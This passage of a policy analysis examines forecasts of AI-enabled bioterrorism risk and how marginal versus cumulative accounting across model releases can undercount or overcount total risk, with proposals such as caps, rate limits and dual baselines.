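Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead broke the risk into six quantities: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The estimate covers only "lone wolf" attacks by individuals or very small groups.

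In the main scenario, AI enables another 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people plan attacks. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before and from 0.15% to 13% after. Their overlap gives little reason to doubt the increase, because both ranges reflect uncertainty about the same quantities. For example, if attacks turn into epidemics half as often as Righetti thinks, both estimates halve and their ratio stays the same.

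The number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that laboratory biologists with PhDs are more likely to try than the people to whom AI gives the ability. Little evidence supports any estimate of how likely people are to try. David Manheim, a researcher interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources.

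Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates were somewhat lower.

| Source of the estimate | What AI can do | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, first survey | Match the top team of virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Experts, first survey | Enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
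| All respondents, second survey | Bring novices' success at laboratory tasks to 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| All respondents, second survey | Bring novices' success at laboratory tasks to 50% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Six-part model, lone attackers only | Help with laboratory work and planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers of that model | Help with laboratory work and planning | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The estimates are closer to one another than one would expect given the uncertainty in each, perhaps partly because they are not fully independent. Righetti also co-wrote the institute's 2025 study, and the institute helped run the survey of reviewers.

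Sceptics have reached a different result by assessing what the models available at the time had added to the risk. Peppin and colleagues cite the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because they offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. This puts the cumulative contribution up to that date at roughly zero, which is compatible with forecasts that more capable models will increase the risk greatly. The commission's conclusion assumes that a model adds little by finding and explaining public information.

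Peppin and colleagues also found no detailed model that connected access to information with harm across the whole chain of steps. Righetti's report partly fills this gap by supplying the missing links, but many of them are judgements. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It defines risk as the number of attacks per year, times the chance that one succeeds, times the harm if it does, but develops only the chance of success. This avoids guessing how many people would attempt an attack, but it gives no estimate of total risk.

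### From the total to a single release

All these forecasts concern a level of ability, so they don't measure how much any one model adds. o3's contribution depends on how risk rises below the level the experts considered. If the risk jumps when a model first matches the top team, o3 could account for the whole increase. If the risk rises in proportion to the test score, o3 would account for about a fifth of the increase, or roughly 0.25 percentage points, because its score of 44% was 9 points above the previous best. A later model with the same score would add nothing under either assumption, even if the yearly risk had reached 1.5%.

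Righetti's main scenario would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion in damage. Righetti notes that this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If ten releases had contributed equally to this increase, each would have added about $10 billion, and a developer who applied the $100 billion standard to one release at a time would never have found severe harm.

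### Safeguards that everyone adopts

In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median forecast of epidemic risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed certain protections. These protections removed about 90% of the increase in risk. TIME reports the 0.4% alongside the 1.5% forecast for the virology test, but the experts gave the 0.4% for the influenza scenario.

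The Forecasting Research Institute usually summarises the protections as defences against jailbreaks and a legal requirement for sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. In its fuller description, frontier models would also have to be closed, and the screening rules would apply in major economies. An expert who expected open-weight models to remain available might have given a figure higher than 0.4%.

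AI could add more than the 0.1-point gap between 0.4% and 0.3%, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening reduced the risk from everything else to 0.2%, AI's remaining contribution would be 0.2 points.

The forecast is a good argument for industry-wide rules. It is much less useful to a single company deciding how much to spend on its own safeguards, because the experts did not estimate what would happen if only one developer acted.

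So far, these conditions are only partly met. Developers still publish capable open-weight models. According to TIME, no law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders when the study appeared in 2025. New American rules on ordering synthetic DNA drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire. Even if those rules require everything the experts had in mind, attackers could still order from countries without such rules.

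## When marginal accounts undercount the total, and when they do not

Marginal figures add up to AI's total contribution if every developer compares its model with the world just before release and somebody adds the results. The sum will be too small if developers ignore small increases or compare a model with a world that already contains an equivalent one, as they may do. The sum can also be too large when an attacker needs two models together.

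### Small increases that nobody records

A total can grow while every increase stays below the threshold that developers regard as meaningful, as in the earlier example of five releases. How much goes unrecorded depends on the size of each increase. If the threshold is 5 in 10,000 and developers record anything smaller as zero, ten releases that each add 4 in 10,000 are recorded as adding nothing, although together they add 40. Ten releases that each add 6 are correctly recorded as adding 60.

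Developers have considerable freedom in setting this line. The Frontier Model Forum observes that all its members' biological thresholds use a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe the uplift that counts, and that each developer has to judge what the word means. A developer can also stay below the line by releasing more often. Under the rule above, an upgrade that adds 12 is meaningful if it is released in one step, but not if it is released in three steps of 4. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger has made this objection to marginal risk in general, pointing out that a company can develop at the same pace in smaller steps.

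In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen argue that a shift towards post-AI baselines would make the undercount worse. With such a baseline, the count restarts at zero with every release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns of "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible release can move the baseline for everyone else. Both arguments are about what could happen, and neither source measures how far it has happened already.

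Developers can avoid much of this undercount by publishing the estimate from each trial instead of writing "no meaningful increase", even when the trial is too small to confirm an increase of 4. Suppose the true increase is 4 in each of ten trials, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 5. No single trial is enough to distinguish the increase from zero. But if the errors are independent, the ten estimates add up to about 40 with a standard error of 5 × √10, or about 16, which is enough to distinguish the total from zero.

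Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms rather than as percentages, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the risk grows. If the yearly risk starts at 30 in 10,000 and every release may raise the current risk by 20%, the first release could add 6 in 10,000 and the tenth about 31, more than the entire original risk. After ten releases, the yearly risk could be about 186 in 10,000.

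*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk. A limit on the percentage by which each release may increase risk would permit such growth. If each release may instead add only a fixed amount, the permitted total grows in proportion to the number of releases, though it could still grow exponentially over time if the number of releases per year did.

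### Substitutes and complements

The other errors come from how models combine. Let a be the increase in risk if only model A exists, b the increase if only B exists, and t the increase if both do. Given B, model A adds t − b. Given A, model B adds t − a. The sum of the two additions is

(t − b) + (t − a) = 2t − a − b,

which is smaller than the true total t exactly when a + b is larger than t. The table shows three invented cases, in units of 1 in 10,000 per year, all with the same true total of 20.

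| Relation between the models | A alone | B alone | Both | What each adds given the other | Sum of those additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Substitutes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Complements | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Models A and B are substitutes if an attacker can use either one for the same purpose. Meta's original test misses this case, since neither of two sufficient models "uniquely" enables anything. Comparing models in order of release avoids this error by assigning the full 20 to the earlier model and zero to the later one. The sum of the marginal figures is too low when each developer treats the other's model as part of the background, for instance when both review models already on the market, or when both are about to release and each expects the other to go ahead. Koessler and colleagues worry about this last situation, in which each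 company may behave recklessly partly because it assumes its competitors will.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero even though the worker has the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies might face similar claims, especially a company that recognised a danger, put safeguards in place and then weakened them, because it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

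When contributions are complements, adding up their marginal effects overcounts the total instead. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on measuring the effects of charity, describes two donors who each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would not have happened without both donors, so each can claim all 15 units, and together they claim 30. Similarly, if one AI model could plan a procedure but not troubleshoot it, and another could only troubleshoot, an attacker might need both. Each developer's marginal contribution would then be the whole increase in risk, and a regulator who added the two figures would get double the true total.

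Nobody seems to have tested directly which error is more common in biology. The similar scores of gpt-oss and its open-weight competitors suggest that general-purpose models have largely overlapping abilities, so chatbots are probably more often substitutes for one another than complements. A chatbot and a specialised biological design tool are more likely to be complements.

### Dividing the total among the models

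Epidemiologists have dealt with the same difficulty for decades, because many diseases have more than one cause. They often calculate an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear without a given exposure. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions for several exposures can add up to more than 100%, and proposes weights that always add up to 100%.

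The fractions of risk attributed to separate causes can fail to add up to their combined share even when the causes don't interact. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which no worker has both of two exposures. The separate fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only about 44.5% of cases. The same can happen with AI models. Suppose the yearly risk without AI is 30 in 10,000, model A adds 6, and model B adds 18 through a separate group of attackers. A's developer, ignoring B, reports that its model causes 6 of 36, or 16.7% of the risk. B's developer, ignoring A, reports 18 of 48, or 37.5%. Together the models cause 24 of 54, or 44.4%. The reported fractions add up to more than this because each developer left the other's model out of the total it divided by. The absolute increases, 6 and 18, do add up to the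 correct 24, which is another reason to prefer them.

Harm that has already happened can also be attributed to the model that was actually used. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching epidemiology, explains that when several sets of causes are each sufficient, the set completed first is responsible for the outcome, even if another would have produced it later. Suppose six attackers used model A and four used model B, each carried out one attack, and all of them could have switched models. There would still have been ten attacks without either one of the models, so the marginal count is zero for each. Counting attacks by the model actually used gives six for A and four for B. This second count is more informative for investigating incidents or deciding liability, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if one model disappeared.

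*Shapley values* recommends using the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, to divide a total before any harm occurs. A model's Shapley value is the average of what it adds on arrival across every possible order in which the models could arrive. Two substitutes worth 20 each add 20 when they arrive first and 0 when they arrive second, so each gets 10. Two complements also get 10 each. The shares always add up to the total. In the essay's AI example, ten people release copies of GPT-2, an early language model, and cause 10 million units of damage that any one of them would have caused alone. Each person's marginal contribution is zero, but each has a Shapley value of 1 million.

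Shapley values assign responsibility fairly, but they would be very hard to use. Calculating them for 20 models would in principle require estimating the risk of 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. The essay acknowledges that large cases need approximation. A Shapley value also doesn't show what a release would change. A tenth copy of a model adds nothing to what attackers can do, but its share is a tenth of the total. Each share also shrinks as more developers release equivalent models. Suppose the total risk is 20 and a regulator limits each developer's share to 5. Two developers with equivalent models would exceed the limit with shares of 10 each, but four would meet it with shares of 5 each, even though the total risk would be the same.

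### When one more unsafe model adds nothing

Substitution is also the reasoning behind the clauses that let Anthropic and OpenAI weaken their safeguards when a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without them. Williams and colleagues say that, even if the two models are equally capable, weakening safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold.

- **Awareness.** Attackers must know about the competitor's unsafe model. Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, because information about its dangerous abilities may not be public.
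- **Low switching costs.** Attackers must be able to move to that model easily. Williams and colleagues think this is usually but not always true, since moving from a closed model to an open one can require more computing power and technical work.
- **No complementarities.** Using both models must be no more helpful than using one. They consider this unlikely.

The first two conditions together determine what share of the people turned away switch successfully, and the earlier calculation about OpenAI's clause depended heavily on that share. If 70% of them know about the competitor's model and 80% of those manage to switch, only 56% get help anyway, so weaker safeguards would still help many more attackers.

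The company also has to establish that its competitor's released model has reached the dangerous level and has weaker safeguards than its own. Anthropic could not determine whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, and a company may know little about safeguards that a competitor keeps confidential. Williams and colleagues add that a company under competitive pressure is likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate everyone else's. Such mistakes would mostly lead to weaker protection.

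They describe two ways in which standards could fall even if every assessment were accurate. In a race to the bottom, one careless company sets the standard, and the others quickly weaken their safeguards to keep up. In the gradual version, several companies each make a small and defensible reduction, and nobody notices the combined effect. This is the same pattern as risk creep, except that the safeguards get weaker rather than the models getting stronger.

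### The argument over one more developer

Krueger goes further than Williams and colleagues by rejecting marginal risk as an excuse altogether. One of Krueger's examples is a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make that risk acceptable.

Most people would not excuse a second laboratory just because the first already poses the same risk, and marginal accounting would not excuse it either. If the accidents are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of an accident from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is almost as large as the first one's. The excuse works only when the two laboratories are substitutes. Williams and colleagues mention that people in biosecurity research sometimes treat the added risk as low when other laboratories already work with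 the same virus. That seems reasonable for the risk that somebody learns how to handle the virus, but much less so for the risk of a leak.

Krueger also argued that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is intolerable, a third or a tenth of it probably is too.

A reply to Krueger gave a counterexample, which concerns superintelligent AI in general rather than biology. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its AI is safe enough not to. The chance of catastrophe is then

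(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%.

It would be 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one. The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points, about 1/31 of the total, because someone else would very probably have built the AI anyway.

The arithmetic is correct, and Krueger accepted that the original estimate had been naive, but noted that it becomes more accurate as the risk gets smaller. With a 1% chance for each developer instead of 80%, the third adds 0.88 points to a total of 2.67%, which is almost exactly a third. This defence relies on two independent accidents being unlikely to both happen when the risk is low, so it doesn't fully carry over to biological misuse. If the same attacker could use any of three models, the third adds nothing, however rare such attackers are.

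The reply's author called the scenario terrible and was not defending the third developer. If each developer takes the other two's actions as given, each reports 2.88 points, for a total of 8.64, less than a tenth of the real danger. If all three agreed to stop, they would remove all 89.28%. Both Krueger and the reply make the point that calculating marginal risk one developer at a time leaves out what the developers could achieve by coordinating.

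### What marginal accounting gets right

Companies nevertheless have good reasons to use marginal figures. A developer controls only its own releases, so withholding a model that adds nothing to an existing open-weight one protects nobody. Tse and colleagues accept this for open-weight models that only replicate abilities people can already get cheaply, and would reserve the most intensive testing for releases that are more capable than the best closed models. Williams and colleagues also call marginal risk a generally sensible approach, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

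The Frontier Model Forum says developers might find a fixed standard unsustainable if others went ahead with weaker safeguards and there were no industry-wide rules. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, makes the related argument that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. This applies to safeguards against a determined attacker who will try every model, but less to safeguards against attackers who try one well-known chatbot and give up.

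The other argument for marginal accounting is that absolute risk is too hard to estimate. This argument is strong, but it supports measuring marginal uplift more than measuring marginal risk. An experiment can show that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 20%. To convert that 15-point increase into a risk, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try. If ten attempts are expected in a decade, the model adds 1.5 expected successes, but if only 0.1 are expected, it adds 0.015. A developer that reports a low marginal risk has therefore made a guess about attackers, even if the report doesn't state it.

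A developer's release decision can also affect what its competitors do. If weakening its safeguards would lead two competitors to weaken theirs, their response is an effect of its decision. A complete marginal account therefore compares the world after a release with the world after a decision not to release, including what others would do in each. Predicting what others would do brings back some of the guesswork that the marginal approach was supposed to avoid.

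### What cumulative baselines get wrong

A fixed-year baseline also counts changes unrelated to AI, and this error can grow over time. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment and better commercial services raise the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 each year, and a developer measures against 2021. By 2031, a model that adds no risk would appear to have added 10 in 10,000. Under a threshold of 5 in 10,000, it would need strict safeguards unnecessarily. If better public-health defences had instead lowered the risk by the same amount, a model that really added 10 in 10,000 would appear harmless.

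Using today's world without AI as the baseline avoids this problem, but nobody can observe that world. Any error in estimating its risk produces an equally large error in the estimate of AI's total contribution. If the present risk were known to be 60 in 10,000 but the risk without AI could be between 20 and 40, AI's contribution could also be between 20 and 40. This uncertainty would not affect the estimated increase from the latest release, because that comparison does not use the risk without AI.

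It is also not always clear what the comparison should remove. Suppose AI software helped a company develop a cheaper way of making DNA, which people then used without further help from AI. A strict comparison would count the added risk as AI's contribution, because the method would have arrived later without AI. But the language models that companies test for biological risk may have played no part in developing it, and restricting them now would not make the method disappear.

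A cumulative account also has to subtract the help that AI gives to defenders. Suppose AI raises the yearly risk from 30 to 60 in 10,000 by helping attackers, and AI-aided outbreak detection then prevents a quarter of all serious attacks. The risk falls to 45, so AI's net contribution is 15. An analyst has to estimate both effects together, because detection prevents more attacks when there are more to detect. Measured separately against the original risk of 30, help for attackers adds 30 and detection removes 7.5, which wrongly suggests a net increase of 22.5. Uplift trials and biology tests of the kind described earlier measure only what a model does for its user, so they leave out AI's help to defenders.

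Measuring each model against a pre-AI baseline avoids undercounting models that can substitute for one another, but a regulator who adds the results will overcount their total contribution. The developers of M and U, the equally capable models in the earlier examples, could each correctly report a gain of 15 points, even though the two models together also add only 15. The regulator needs an estimate for all the models together.

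### Choosing the comparison for the decision

The right comparison is between the worlds that a decision could bring about. In the invented example at the beginning, the yearly risk rose from 30 to 60 in 10,000 over five releases, of which only release 2 was open-weight. Applied to that example, this comparison gives a different figure for each of four decisions.

| Decision | What to compare | Risk at stake, in 10,000 per year |
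|---|---|---|
| Whether company A should make release 5 | The world with release 5 and the world with only the first four | 8 |
| Whether to require effective safeguards on all closed models now | The present world and a world where attackers have only release 2 | 19 |
| Whether a rule for all models from the start would have been worthwhile | The present world and today's world with AI removed | 30 |
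| How much to spend on defence | The present risk from every source | 60 |

Company A's figure of 8 is correct for its own decision if release 4 stays on the market. If release 5 were open-weight, company A would also have to consider whether release 4 might be withdrawn later. If company B withdrew release 4 after a year, attackers would have only release 3 without release 5, so release 5 would then be adding 12. An open-weight release remains available after closed models are withdrawn, so a comparison made on release day can understate the risk it adds.

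The marginal figure is the wrong one for common rules, because a rule changes what many developers do at once, as with the three developers. But the full cumulative contribution is too high for a rule adopted late. Nobody can recall release 2, so safeguards on closed models could now remove at most 19 of the 30.

Spending on defence should depend on the whole risk, including the part that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose better detection and protective equipment would halve the risk from every kind of biological attack, a reduction of 30 in 10,000. Even a cumulative account, which includes only the attacks due to AI, would understate the benefit at 15 in 10,000. A marginal account, which includes only the attacks due to the latest release, would put it at 4.

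### Proposals for keeping both counts

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline, and that they disclose more about the factors behind the risk. Doing so would take almost no effort and would prevent a good deal of confusion. Ziosi and colleagues observe that mature safety-critical industries mostly judge acceptability against a stable baseline. But a baseline can still move after it is named, so a developer could honestly disclose a post-AI baseline while the total continued to grow.

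A stronger requirement would be to compare each new model with both the best existing models and no AI. A trial would then need three groups, and so about 50% more participants than a trial with two groups of the same size. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 show that a developer can provide both comparisons. The marginal difference would often be too small for such a trial to detect, but readers would see it beside the difference from no AI and could check whether a series of insignificant steps had become a significant total. Automated tests would require even less extra work, since a developer could publish the new model's score with those of the best existing model and a novice using a search engine.

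Some proposals go beyond reporting and set limits, but the difficulty is what those limits apply to. *CENTRY* (2026) estimates and regulates the risk from an AI system by rating its data, hardware and models. This might reveal which part of a system is dangerous, but ten systems could each stay within their limits while their combined risk became intolerable. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would require safety buffers for AI, much as bank regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Its first measure, for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. It scores autonomy and reach relative to the current frontier. If the most autonomous system became twice as autonomous by this scoring, another model's autonomy score of 0.5 would fall to 0.25 even though that model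 had not changed. The proposal treats this re-anchoring as an advantage, and it may help in deciding which models deserve attention first, but for counting a total it has the same fault as a post-AI baseline.

A cap on the total would address the problem directly. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 15 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. In the example of five releases, the first two would add 11 in 10,000, and the third would bring the total to 18, which exceeds the cap. The regulator would then have to decide whether company A should give up release 3 or company B should withdraw something to make room. Allocating the allowance first come, first served would reward companies for releasing early. An open-weight model would use up its part of the allowance permanently, whereas a closed model's part might become available again if its developer withdrew the model. That would be a good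 reason to count open releases more heavily against the cap.

The cap would also require a tolerable level of risk that people outside the companies could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' safety policies and gave all of them less than 25% for defining their risk tolerance in this way. It also marked down Google DeepMind's framework for allowing small increases in risk relative to competitors to justify a release. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a regulator would probably have to define the cap by abilities, such as novices' success at a set of harmless laboratory tasks, rather than by a yearly probability.

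A limit on the rate of increase might be easier to agree on. Krueger mentions the idea but had not seen anyone propose it. It would remove the advantage of taking smaller steps, since three increases of 4 in a year would count the same as one of 12. It would have to apply to the whole industry because, as Krueger points out, ten companies that each add 1% in a month together add about 10%. By itself, a rate limit would not cap the total. At 5 in 10,000 per year, AI would have added 50 in 10,000 after a decade. But the limit would give defenders time, and if new defences removed 4 in 10,000 per year over that decade, the net increase would be only 10 in 10,000.

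The Frontier Model Forum suggests a milder commitment, under which each developer would keep its safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to do the same. That would discourage a race to the bottom, provided that "current" did not come to mean the weakest company's standards. It would not stop risk creep. If every company's safeguards continue to stop 90% of attackers while the models' help becomes twice as dangerous, the danger from the remaining 10% also doubles, even though every company has kept the commitment.

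Alaga and Chen's last recommendation is that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This makes the cumulative count useful as a warning even if nobody can agree on a cap. Suppose a yearly risk of 60 in 10,000 would be unacceptable, the risk is rising by 6 in 10,000 each year, and effective countermeasures take two years to put in place. Work on them then has to begin when the risk reaches 48 in 10,000, even if the latest release added very little.
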